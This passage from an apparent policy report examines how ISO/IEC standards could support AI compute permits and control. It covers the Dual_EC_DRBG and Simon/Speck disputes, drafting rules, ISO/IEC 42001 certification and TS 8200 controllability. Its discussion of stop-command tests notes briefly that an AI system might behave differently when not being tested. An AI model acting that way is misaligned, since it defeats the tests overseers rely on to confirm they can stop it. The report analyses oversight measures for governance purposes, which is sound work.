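Someone who knows $d$ can try the few possible values of the missing digits, recover $sQ$, multiply it by $d$ and get the next state. From then on they can predict every number the generator produces. Nobody else can tell from the two points whether anyone knows $d$.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. ISO/IEC removed the generator only after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the NSA made the suspected back door a public scandal. Newcastle University's account mentions no vote count and no objection from a national body when the committee first included the generator. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew $d$, but the episode shows that a mechanism can pass international review even when reviewers cannot rule out a weakness in it.

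### Simon and Speck

The NSA returned to SC 27 in October 2014 and asked it to add two ciphers, Simon and Speck, to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard on lightweight encryption. The ciphers were for small devices such as door locks and light bulbs. In the first round of comments, Russia and the United States supported the proposal, and Germany and Norway opposed it. SC 27 made two of the ciphers' NSA designers editors of the project, so they were responsible for responding to their own critics.

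Experts objected that the ciphers were too new and outside researchers had not studied them enough. They also objected to a version of Speck that encrypts data in blocks of only 48 bits. With blocks that small, a user should change keys after about $2^{24}$ blocks, or 100 megabytes. The NSA eventually withdrew every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits.

Dual_EC_DRBG made these arguments harder to settle. Some experts asked for proof that the ciphers had no back door. The NSA's delegate replied that such a proof is impossible for this kind of cipher and that no block cipher in ISO/IEC's standards had one. According to Newcastle University, experts at the April 2016 meeting in Tampa voted 16 to 8 against moving to a committee draft. The project continued anyway, and national bodies voted on three successive drafts.

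| Ballot closed | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| By October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Another 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, more than voted either way. The second ballot reached the two-thirds majority that can settle doubts about consensus, but the working group decided there was still sustained opposition. The same votes would have failed at the enquiry stage, where a draft is rejected if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, because seven of the 22 were against.

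The NSA's explanation of its design, published in June 2017, relied mostly on other people's research. Experts used its figures to calculate how much of each cipher the best attacks left unbroken. For most versions of Simon they got between 12.5% and 27.8%, although the NSA had claimed at least 25% for every version. The NSA said the experts had misread the document, and it later halved one of the estimates behind the calculation. It would not say whether it knew of unpublished attacks.

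When the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation. The group said it was not judging the ciphers' security. An NSA official told Tech Monitor that they were "good block ciphers with solid security". Schneier, an independent cryptographer, doubted that they contained back doors (*Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, 2018).

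A different subcommittee did put the ciphers into ISO/IEC standards later that year. SC 31, which covers barcodes and radio tags, published one standard for using Simon in radio tags and another for Speck. A proposer that loses in one committee can sometimes succeed in another with different experts.

### What the disputes imply for permit keys

Some proposed permit systems would require AI chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, signed with a secret key. Whoever holds the key could shut down another country's data centres by refusing to sign. The worry about Dual_EC_DRBG was that someone might have hidden power over other people's computers. A permit system would be openly designed to give the key holder such power, and the power would be greater because the holder could stop the computers as well as spy on them.

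Experts could check that the signatures were secure, but not how a government would use the key in a crisis. The NSA asked SC 27 to judge its ciphers on technical merit alone. That request did not persuade its critics, and it would make even less sense here. The standard would at least have to let countries share control of the key, for example by requiring signatures from several of them. A country that relied on foreign chips might still refuse to depend on any key it did not hold.

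The chip designers would also have to answer detailed questions. A manufacturer might want to keep its circuits secret for commercial reasons, and a security agency might not want to reveal weaknesses it knows about. The NSA's refusal to answer such questions helped eight countries stop the Simon and Speck ciphers in SC 27, even though more countries supported them than opposed them. Anyone proposing permit keys should expect at least as much opposition and should let someone else edit the text.

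Winning the vote would not ensure that the losing country adopts the standard either. China lost the vote on WAPI and kept it for domestic use, and it could do the same with a design for its own AI chips. The United States could also ignore a Chinese design. Two incompatible licensing systems, each controlled by one government, would do little to help either country verify what the other was training.

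A standard for counting compute and recording the result would avoid much of this conflict, because it would not give anyone the power to switch off a chip. Countries would still argue about who could see the records and whether a foreign measuring device might leak secrets. But they could inspect the method, run it on their own machines and compare the results. SC 42 would therefore do better to start with this standard and leave the keys for a separate document.

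## What the drafting rules allow a standard to require

Drafting rules would limit what SC 42 could put in whichever compute standard it wrote first. The main rules are in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which every committee has to follow. Part 1 still refers to the 2021 edition of Part 2. ISO/IEC 17007 also gives committees guidance on writing requirements that someone can later check. Its second edition, *Conformity assessment*, came out in February 2026.

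According to ISO, a committee can now appoint a project editor, whose job includes making sure a draft follows Part 2. If the committee doesn't appoint one, the project leader has to do this.

### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Part 2 gives four ordinary verbs fixed meanings. The examples show how each might appear in a standard on compute records.

| Verb | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
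| Shall | Requirement | The operator shall record the compute that each training run uses. |
| Should | Recommendation | The operator should update the record every hour. |
| May | Permission | The operator may combine records from several buildings on one site. |
| Can | Possibility or ability | A faulty sensor can cause an undercount. |

Drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of physics or a national statute. They avoid "may not", which could express either a ban or a possibility.

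A "shall" in a standard applies only to companies that claim conformity. They have to meet every "shall" that applies to them, but they can disregard every "should". An editor who needs consensus can therefore change a disputed "shall" to a "should", and the clause will no longer affect whether a company conforms.

### Requirements that somebody can check

Under Part 2, a requirement must state objectively verifiable criteria. Drafters cannot ask for something "sufficiently strong", because two inspectors could disagree about whether it was. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), gives "2 m ± 5 cm" as an example of a detailed requirement and "safe" as an example of a general one. A law can simply require a product to be safe, but an ISO/IEC committee has to work out what an inspector would measure.

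ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, a 2016 guide to an older edition of the rules, advises committees to describe results, with limits and tolerances where relevant. A test method should explain how to choose samples, use the equipment and record the data. It should also state what result counts as a pass and how much measurement uncertainty is acceptable.

"The operator shall keep accurate records of compute" would fail this test, but "The recorded total shall differ from the reference measurement by no more than 5%" would pass, as long as the standard also explained how to make the reference measurement.

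Committees don't always apply the rule strictly. All ISO management system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, share text that requires a policy "appropriate to the purpose of the organization". An auditor has to judge what is appropriate.

### Performance, design and law

ISO/IEC says committees should specify performance instead of design whenever possible, because this leaves room for innovation and different technologies. For example, a standard on monitoring data centres might require an operator to detect the removal of any chip within an hour, but it would not normally require a particular make of camera.

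Performance requirements can be harder to check than design requirements. An inspector can see whether a camera is there, but showing that a chip resists tampering takes skilled people who try to break it. Some requirements have to specify design, such as the message format for chips that report their own use.

Part 2 also bars legal and contractual requirements from standards. A committee cannot write "the operator shall obey its country's export laws" or set the compensation a supplier owes for a faulty meter. The operator and supplier may well have these duties, but the duties come from a law or a contract.

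### Separating the requirements from the checking

ISO/IEC 17007 covers standards, regulations and other documents that set requirements. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), divides their provisions into three categories:

- requirements for the object, such as how accurately a data centre records compute;
- methods for a particular checking activity, such as how to test the meter;
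- rules for conformity assessment as a whole, such as how a certifier reaches a decision and when it checks again.

The first of the five principles in ISO/IEC 17007 is to keep these types of provision separate. The second is neutrality between the parties who might do the checking. The third is a "functional approach", which treats conformity assessment as a series of functions. CEN lists these functions as selecting what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing it, deciding, and issuing a statement of the result. The other two principles are comparable results and good practice.

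Neutrality is the drafting rule that matters most for AI. ISO says a standard must be usable by a manufacturer or supplier (the first party), a user or purchaser (the second party) and an independent body (the third party). The committee cannot express a preference among them, so it can write a test method with thresholds but cannot specify who should carry out the test.

A standard for an AI system therefore cannot itself require an independent auditor. The rule prohibits "An accredited laboratory shall test the stop function" but allows "The system shall stop within five seconds when tested by the method in Annex B". The developer can run that test and declare that its own system conforms.

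Letting developers check their own conformity looks like a serious weakness for advanced AI, where the developer knows most about the system and has the most to gain from a pass. But it also lets a small firm with a harmless product use the same test as a large developer without paying for an outside audit. ISO recommends a risk assessment before anyone decides how conformity will be checked, and governments can set stricter rules for riskier systems. This division of work is reasonable, but buyers have to understand that a claim of conformity may rest on the developer's word alone.

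Only a law, a contract or a separate certification scheme can require an independent auditor. SC 42 could write rules for such a scheme in another document, or in a separate part that can be applied on its own, but it would first have to consult CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. ISO's environmental committee, for example, worked with CASCO on ISO 14065, which covers bodies that verify greenhouse gas claims, and its food committee worked with CASCO on a standard for auditors of food safety management. SC 42's own standard for AI certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, is also separate from ISO/IEC 42001.

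CEN makes an exception for standards that the EU requests to support a law. These may include conformity assessment requirements if the EU asks for them and CEN's technical board approves. The exception covers only European standards, so SC 42 could not use it for an ISO/IEC text.

Using a type of document that is quicker to produce would not get around neutrality either. ISO exempts publicly available specifications from the formal rule, but only because they have less consensus behind them. It says that nobody should use them as stand-alone requirements in internationally accepted conformity assessment, and that committees should still correct inappropriate references to conformity assessment. The rule applies in full to technical specifications, which otherwise look like the best first step for compute permits.

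ISO's staff are supposed to hold back a draft that affects conformity assessment until they have evidence that the committee consulted CASCO. The guide lists words that should prompt a closer look, including "approval", "inspection", "registration" and "surveillance". A draft on compute permits would probably contain all four. Even so, CEN acknowledges that several European standards included conformity assessment material, mainly because their drafters misunderstood the policy.

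Two further restrictions affect how a committee could divide the work between standards. A standard for a product or system cannot make conformity depend on a quality management standard such as ISO 9001. ISO's guide applies this rule only to quality management, so it is less clear whether a standard for AI systems could require ISO/IEC 42001, but the same reasoning seems to apply. ISO/IEC also bars management system standards from setting test methods or performance limits for an organisation's products and services, so a limit on what a model can do would not belong in a revision of ISO/IEC 42001.

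### What this means for compute permits

The table applies these rules to the main parts of a permit system.

| Part of the system | Can an ISO/IEC standard provide it? | Who else has to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the permit | Yes | Governments, if they want to use it |
| Evidence of compute use | Yes | Governments, to decide who can demand it |
| Method for measuring compute | Yes, including the permitted error | Nobody, unless a law makes it compulsory |
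| Competence of assessors | Yes, in a separate document or part | Accreditation bodies, to check it |
| Independent audit | Not as a condition in the technical standard | A legislature, customer or certification scheme |
| Compute limit | Possibly, but a blank value is better | The regulator, to fill in the number |
| Duty to hold a permit | No | A legislature |
| Authority to grant or refuse permits | No | A government, or several by treaty |
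| Penalties | No | A legislature |

An ISO/IEC standard could describe how to check an application against published criteria, but it could not give officials the power to refuse one, for example because they distrusted the applicant's government. The introduction to ISO/IEC 17007 does mention rules for issuing approvals, licences and permissions. However, that sentence covers regulations as well as standards, and it treats all three as statements that somebody has met specified requirements.

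Some standards need a registration authority, a single organisation that assigns unique identifiers and keeps a register of them. This is the closest thing to an authority that a standard can lead to. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the committee recommends an organisation after a public call, and the technical management board appoints it. The organisation can charge fees only to recover its costs. A registration authority could give every permit a unique number so that a data centre did not confuse permits from two countries, but it would not decide who could train a model.

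### A numerical limit

A compute limit is a borderline case. The clause "a training run shall not use more than $10^{26}$ FLOP" is clear, and an inspector could check it with a suitable measurement method. The rule on verifiability does not exclude it.

The drafting rules' preference for performance requirements makes a compute limit less attractive, because the limit would restrict what goes into a model when the concern is what the model can do afterwards. Supporters of the limit could answer that the preference applies only "whenever possible", and that inspectors cannot test a model's abilities before it is trained.

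Differences in national law are a bigger problem. ISO/IEC says that any options to accommodate them should be few and make up only a minority of the requirements. A long list of national compute limits would not fit that guidance.

The committee could instead write "the total compute of the run shall not exceed the limit stated in the permit". Each regulator would fill in its own number, while the standard fixed the unit, what to count and how to deal with measurement error. Suppose the meter records $C$ FLOP, the true figure could be higher by a fraction $u$ of that amount, and the permit allows $L$. A strict rule would pass the run only if

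$$C(1+u) \le L.$$

With a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP and an uncertainty of 5%, a reading of $9.7 \times 10^{25}$ would fail, because the true total could be about $1.02 \times 10^{26}$. The developer would have to stop at a reading of about $9.5 \times 10^{25}$. Without an agreed rule for handling uncertainty, one country could pass this run and another could fail it, even if both used the same limit and meter.

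A standard could also define classes of training run, which ISO's guide allows. Class 1 might cover runs up to $10^{25}$ FLOP and Class 2 those up to $10^{26}$. Each government would then decide which classes need a permit. This would give regulators common terms, but the boundaries would become outdated as training runs grew.

The blank value is probably the best choice for the main standard, but a government could enter a number so high that no developer would ever reach it. Two countries could then both use the standard correctly while one restricted almost nothing.

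### Rewriting "human control"

An inspector could not check compliance with a clause such as "the developer shall keep the system under human control". The clause does not define control or specify how much is enough, and the developer may not be the company that runs the system.

In the earlier example of an AI agent that writes software and installs it on a company's servers, a committee could replace the clause with four narrower ones. The numbers are illustrative.

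| Clause | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The system shall end all its actions within five seconds of a stop command from an authorised operator. | Give the command at random moments during 200 varied tasks and time the response on the servers. | All 200 responses take five seconds or less. |
| The system shall not carry out an action listed in Annex A before an authorised operator approves it. | Instruct the system to carry out each listed action 50 times, and withhold approval. | The servers record none of these actions. |
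| The system shall log every action in a file that it cannot alter. | Compare the log with the servers' own record of 1,000 actions, then make 50 attempts to alter the log through the system's account. | The log contains all 1,000 actions and every attempt fails. |
| The organisation running the system shall have an authorised operator acknowledge each alert within two minutes. | Send 20 unannounced alerts at random hours over 30 days. | An operator acknowledges all 20 in time. |

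The clauses follow the drafting rules fairly well. They specify results, leave the design open and do not name a tester, so the developer, a customer or an outside laboratory could do the testing. The fourth clause applies to the organisation running the system, so a developer could not show that it had met this clause before selling the product.

Passing the tests still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how reliably a system stops. If a system ignores the stop command with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 200 is $(1-p)^{200}$. A system that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance, and that could still be too unreliable for an agent with access to important servers. More attempts would reduce the uncertainty but make testing more expensive.

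The rewriting also leaves out much of what people mean by human control. An operator could approve every request without reading it and acknowledge every alert without understanding it. The list in Annex A might omit an action that turns out to be dangerous, and an agent can do a lot of damage in five seconds. The tests also rely on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, an assumption that AI control researchers would not accept.

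The committee could add clauses about operators' training or attacks by outside testers, but it could never list every way to lose control. It could keep the original sentence in the introduction as an aim, but nobody would have to meet it. A law could do more by keeping the broad duty and treating the four clauses as minimum evidence. CEN notes that technical conformity can be a precondition for legal compliance. If a law treated conformity only as a precondition, a developer whose agent had passed every test could still be liable if its operators lost control of it.

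## Management system, risk and impact assessment standards for AI

Several of the largest AI companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. A certified company must run a process for deciding which AI risks it will accept, and keep records showing that it follows the process. The standard sets no limit on what a model can do. It dates from 2023, and Europe has since adopted the same text. SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, published its version in May 2026.

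### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services can apply ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), the identical Indian edition. Its clauses follow the same order as those in ISO's quality and information security standards, so a company that already has a management system based on one of them can extend it to AI.

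The company first decides which activities its AI management system will cover. It has to consider relevant laws and the needs of interested parties, such as customers and regulators, but it sets the scope itself. If it includes only one division, the word "organization" in the standard means only that division. Top management then adopts an AI policy, makes someone responsible for ensuring that the system conforms to the standard, and has someone report on how well the system is working.

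The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable when it does the risk assessment. It has to consider the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and estimate how likely they are where it can. Repeated assessments must be able to give consistent and comparable results. Managers chosen by the company approve a plan for dealing with the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

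The company also has to assess each AI system's impact on individuals and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. For example, the risk assessment for a recruitment tool might focus mainly on lawsuits and lost customers, but the impact assessment would have to consider the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects. The company must take the impact assessment's results into account in its risk assessment, but it decides whether to show them to anyone outside.

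After choosing and applying its controls, the company monitors whether they work. It conducts internal audits, which its own staff can do if they are impartial, and top management reviews the results. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so a harmful model is not automatically one. When somebody finds a nonconformity, the company has to correct it, look for the cause and for similar failures, and check that the correction worked.

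Most of these steps leave a record that an auditor can examine.

| Step | What the company must document |
|---|---|
| Scope and policy | The boundaries of the management system and the AI policy |
| Risk assessment | The process and the results of every assessment |
| Impact assessment | The results of every assessment |
| Risk treatment | The controls, the reasons for choosing them, and the results |
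| Competence | Evidence that staff have the skills they need |
| Monitoring | The results |
| Internal audit | How the company carried out its audit programme, and the results |
| Management review | The results |
| Correction | Each nonconformity, the action taken and the outcome |

The company sets its own timetable for assessments, audits and reviews. It must also reassess risks when "significant changes" are proposed or occur, but the standard does not define "significant".

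### The controls in Annex A

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Subject | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data used for the AI system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess possible effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test the system and the criteria for using each test |
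| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let people report harm from the system |
| Use | 3 | Make sure people use the system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities between the parties |

Almost all the controls contain the word "shall", but a company does not have to adopt them all. It decides which controls its risks require, compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any, and adds its own where necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded.

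A company can justify leaving out a control on the grounds that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or that no law or other outside rule requires it. For example, an accountancy firm that uses a chatbot it bought could leave out the control on preparing data because it does not train models. An auditor could reject that reason if the firm had trained the chatbot further on its clients' letters.

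This approach lets the accountancy firm and a frontier developer use the same standard, but it makes the choice of controls depend heavily on the quality of the risk assessment. A developer that wrongly considers a risk minor can leave out the control that would have revealed the mistake.

Annex B contains guidance on each control. Companies have to consider the guidance, but they don't have to follow it or explain why they haven't. For example, the control on reporting concerns requires only that a company have a process for reporting them. Annex B recommends that staff be able to report anonymously or confidentially, that they be protected from reprisals, and that investigators have proper powers.

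### The control on computing resources

Control A.4.5 comes closest to dealing with compute. It requires an organisation to "document information about the system and computing resources utilized for the AI system". The guidance suggests four kinds of information:

- what resources the system needs, for example to run on a small device;
- where the resources are, such as on the company's premises or in the cloud;
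- processing resources, including networks and storage;
- the hardware's effects, such as its cost or environmental impact.

A note such as "we train on rented graphics chips in an Irish data centre with 40 petabytes of storage" would probably satisfy the control. Nobody could calculate the compute used from it, because it leaves out the number of chips, their actual speed and how long they ran. The control does not mention FLOP, set any limit or require the company to report to an authority.

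The guidance on data is firmer, because documentation "should" cover the data's origin, quality and known biases, among other things, whereas information about computing resources "can" include the four items above.

Other controls do not fill the gap. The control on event logs requires logging at least while an AI system is in use, but lets the company decide whether to log anything during training. The guidance on social impacts mentions that developing AI can take a lot of computing, but only in connection with energy, water and other environmental effects.

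Internal approval is the nearest thing to a permit in ISO/IEC 42001. The guidance recommends that companies consider which approvals they need at each stage of development, and the control on deployment requires them to meet "appropriate requirements" before deploying a system. The company chooses those requirements, which apply after training.

A developer could still add its own control, such as logging the FLOP used in every training run and requiring board approval for any run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Internal auditors would then have to check whether staff followed this control, because they audit against the company's own requirements as well as the standard's. But the company could raise the limit at any time.

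### Guidance on risk, impact and governance

Three other standards give companies guidance on parts of this process. Of the four, only ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that a company can meet or fail to meet. A developer that claims to be "aligned with ISO/IEC 42005" may have done excellent work, but it has not passed a fixed test.

ISO/IEC 23894 is a 26-page guide to managing risks specific to AI. According to ISO/IEC (2023), any organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for help deciding how much risk to accept and for more detail on where AI risks come from.

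An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 summarises seven sources of AI risk, including poor data, a lack of transparency and the level of automation. The entry on hardware covers defective components and moving trained models between systems. The list does not include the scale of a training run or a model's dangerous abilities. It is not meant to be complete, so a developer can add these, but a developer that leaves them out does not have to explain why.

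ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, how to document it and how to connect it to risk management (ISO/IEC, 2025). An assessment before a large training run could lead the developer to cancel the run, while one just before release can affect only what happens to the finished model. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process that covers the consequences of development as well as use, but it does not specifically require an assessment before training.

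ISO/IEC 38507 helps an organisation's governing body, such as a board of directors, oversee the use of AI and decide how much risk the organisation should take. SC 42 developed it with SC 40, JTC 1's subcommittee for IT governance. It is useful alongside ISO/IEC 42001, which gives its main leadership duties to top management, because the board would normally decide whether to spend billions on a training run.

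ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has also begun work on guidance for implementing ISO/IEC 42001. More guidance could make companies' assessments better and easier to compare, but it could not add requirements to the standard.

### A certified developer plans a large training run

Larkfield, a fictitious developer, sells a coding assistant and wants to train a much larger model. It plans to use 60,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, for 100 days. That comes to about $5.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

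Larkfield could leave its research division outside the management system and get a certificate for the coding assistant alone. We assume it takes the more demanding option of including all its model development.

Larkfield's risk team concludes that the new model might help criminals break into computer networks. Under the company's own criteria, this risk is acceptable if Larkfield tests the model before release. The chief technology officer approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. The impact assessment covers misuse of the released model at length but has only one paragraph on training. For control A.4.5, an engineer records the location of the data centre, the type of chip and the amount of storage.

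Auditors from a certification body visit in March and check a sample of records. They find no evidence that two engineers are competent in risk assessment. Larkfield fixes this, checks whether anyone else has the same problem and receives its certificate. Training starts in April. In June the managers decide to run the chips for 200 days instead of 100, which doubles the total compute to about $10^{27}$ FLOP.

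The extension probably counts as a significant change, so Larkfield should reassess the risks. If Larkfield doesn't, the auditors could record a nonconformity at their next visit, but by then the model might already exist. If Larkfield reassesses the risks and accepts them again, it has met the standard. In either case, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to ask anyone outside the company.

| Question | What the certificate shows |
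|---|---|
| Did Larkfield have a process for assessing AI risks? | Yes, for the activities in scope when the auditors visited |
| Did staff follow it? | Yes, as far as the auditors could tell from their sample |
| Were the risk criteria strict enough? | Only that Larkfield had criteria and applied them |
| How much compute did the run use? | Nothing |
| Did an authority approve the run? | Nothing |
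| Is the finished model safe? | Nothing directly |

### Which AI companies have certificates

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and said it was the first major cloud provider to get one. Anthropic (2025) announced its own the following January. Both companies used the certification body Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits. IBM has a certificate for the management system behind its Granite models and says it was the first developer of open-source models to get one.

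Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Microsoft has certificates for several products, including the office assistants named in Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* has the broadest description, which refers to the company's models as well as its products.

| Company | What the company says is covered |
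|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; the announcement names no products |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| IBM | The AI management system for Granite language models |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as AI producer and provider |

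None of these descriptions mentions training runs or amounts of compute. Scopes that name a product can also be misread. A certificate that names the Gemini app covers how Google manages AI for that app, not how safe the app is. Certificates also don't extend to customers, and AWS warns that its customers are not "automatically certified by association".

A company can also use ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists it among the standards the company "references", alongside the US government's AI risk management framework. Referencing the standard commits xAI to much less than an outside audit would.

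Anthropic says its certificate provides "independent validation" that it has a comprehensive framework for dealing with AI risks, while Google Cloud notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Both statements can be true, because auditors can confirm that a framework exists without deciding what it contains.

Certifiers can be more cautious than their clients about what a certificate shows. EY CertifyPoint states on Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, that the document gives no assurance about how well the organisation performs, explaining that auditors examine only samples. The same limitation would apply to an audit under ISO/IEC 42001.

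### Does certification change behaviour?

Some evidence comes from older management system standards such as ISO 9001. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay also grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

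ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is probably a better comparison for AI because it is about harm to other people. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no limit on the harm itself. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's history of emissions and compliance and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

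These results suggest that a process standard can improve outcomes it does not directly regulate. But neither study assigned certificates at random, so well-run organisations may have been more likely both to get certified and to improve anyway. The polluting facilities also faced legal limits and government inspections. AI developers face much less outside measurement of their training runs, so a certificate might well change their behaviour less.

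It would also be hard to repeat this research for ISO/IEC 42001. AWS, one of the first large companies to be certified, has had its certificate for only about two years. Researchers would need a measure of harm that is comparable across developers, as emissions are. AWS passed its first follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings, which shows that it still met the standard but not that certification had changed anything.

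### Paperwork or preparation?

The obvious criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can pass an audit by producing good documents. Larkfield chose its own scope, risk criteria and controls, then hired auditors to check that it had followed them. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Companies must monitor whether their controls work, but they choose how to measure this.

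The main defence of process standards is that they make later legal requirements easier to apply and check. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue that laws should set the thresholds and standards should make them workable. They credit ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, with helping companies put the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, into practice. The dates fit this argument quite well, since ISO and the IEC first published ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005 and the GDPR took effect in 2018. But the GDPR also brought regulators and large fines, so it is hard to tell how much the standard contributed.

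Wasi and colleagues accept that ISO/IEC 27001 deals with how an organisation works, while AI rules must also deal with how models behave. They propose a machine-readable "risk manifest" for each AI system, which would list the energy used for training, how the developer measured it, what hardware the developer used and how heavily. An inspector would learn much more about compute from this manifest than from control A.4.5.

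The defence is more convincing for compute records than for the safety of models. Suppose a new law required developers to log every training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP. A certified developer would already have people responsible for its AI records, rules for protecting documents from improper changes, a process for dealing with suppliers such as cloud companies, and regular internal audits. It would mainly need to add a way to measure and log compute. A developer with no management system would have to build all of this first.

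These arrangements would catch honest mistakes much better than deliberate cheating, because the company's own staff would keep and protect the log. A regulator could reasonably treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a permit applicant can keep proper records, but would still need an independent measurement of how much compute the applicant used.

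## Standards on controllability, human oversight and functional safety

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows how a company manages AI, but not whether anyone could stop one of its systems. SC 42 covers that in separate documents. The main one is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability. Others cover human oversight, AI in safety equipment, and testing.

### How ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes control

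Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, such as a monitoring program. An AI system can't be its own controller. If a developer builds stop and override functions into a product, TS 8200 treats them as a second system alongside the AI.

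A state is a stage of operation, such as training a model or saving it to disk. Designers have to reduce a huge range of internal values to a manageable list of states. Each state should be meaningful for the system's work, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people (through logs, for example) and be reachable through defined operations. ISO/IEC accepts that the list may never be complete for deep learning, because nobody can predict all of a model's possible outputs.

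A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any that is uncertain. A failure does not necessarily put a system in an unsafe state. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit-scoring system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay.

A system can change state because a controller instructs it to, because it meets a condition set in advance, or because of an outside event. Some changes need a period of adjustment, as when a vehicle speeds up and has to adapt to greater air resistance before it settles into its new state. If a change fails, the system can return to its original state and try again. But the system's effects on its surroundings may be permanent, and ISO/IEC wants designers to consider this carefully in fields such as manufacturing.

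Controllers act through control points, which can be software functions, physical switches or signal receivers. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over. The new controller still has to give an instruction to stop or change anything. The transfer itself uses resources such as time and energy, and can affect the surroundings.

During a transfer of control, an operator might not know which steps the system has finished, and the system might not have registered that the operator has taken over. Taking over can include a confirmation, which helps with the second problem.

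TS 8200's introduction says that a transfer "ideally" happens within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The original proposal, which ISO/IEC circulated to members, said more firmly that a transfer "should be easily executable" within such limits. Neither text gives a figure for "reasonable", which is understandable in a document that covers systems ranging from chatbots to vehicles.

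The final clause covers verification, which checks that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. It includes functional tests, such as whether a stop command works, and non-functional tests, such as how quickly it works. Two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Suppose the AI agent from the earlier example, which writes software and installs it on a company's servers, is moving 60,000 customer accounts to a new database at 50 per second. Partway through, it starts to mix up customers' addresses. A monitoring program checks a sample every 30 seconds and takes another five seconds to raise an alert.

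The number of damaged accounts $N$ depends on the agent's speed $r$ and on the time it takes to detect the problem, transfer control and stop the agent:

$$N = r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{transfer}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

The table compares an operator who needs 20 seconds to take over with a monitoring program that can take over by itself. The detection times are worst-case values.

| | Operator takes over | Monitoring program takes over |
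|---|---|---|
| Detection | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Transfer | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| Stopping | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 57 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Damaged accounts | 2,850 | 1,900 |

The agent stops two seconds after the command, so it would pass the five-second test suggested earlier for a clause on human control, but most of the damage happens before anyone gives the command. Checking every five seconds would reduce the operator's figure to 1,600 accounts, which is lower than the figure for automatic takeover with the slower checks.

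A person may need more than twenty seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton asked 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 mph to take over from the automation at random intervals, according to Claims Journal (2017). The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the researchers advised designers to consider the whole range instead of the average, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. These drivers were already in their seats and faced no emergency. An operator who supervises several agents might take two minutes, by which time the agent would have damaged 7,850 accounts.

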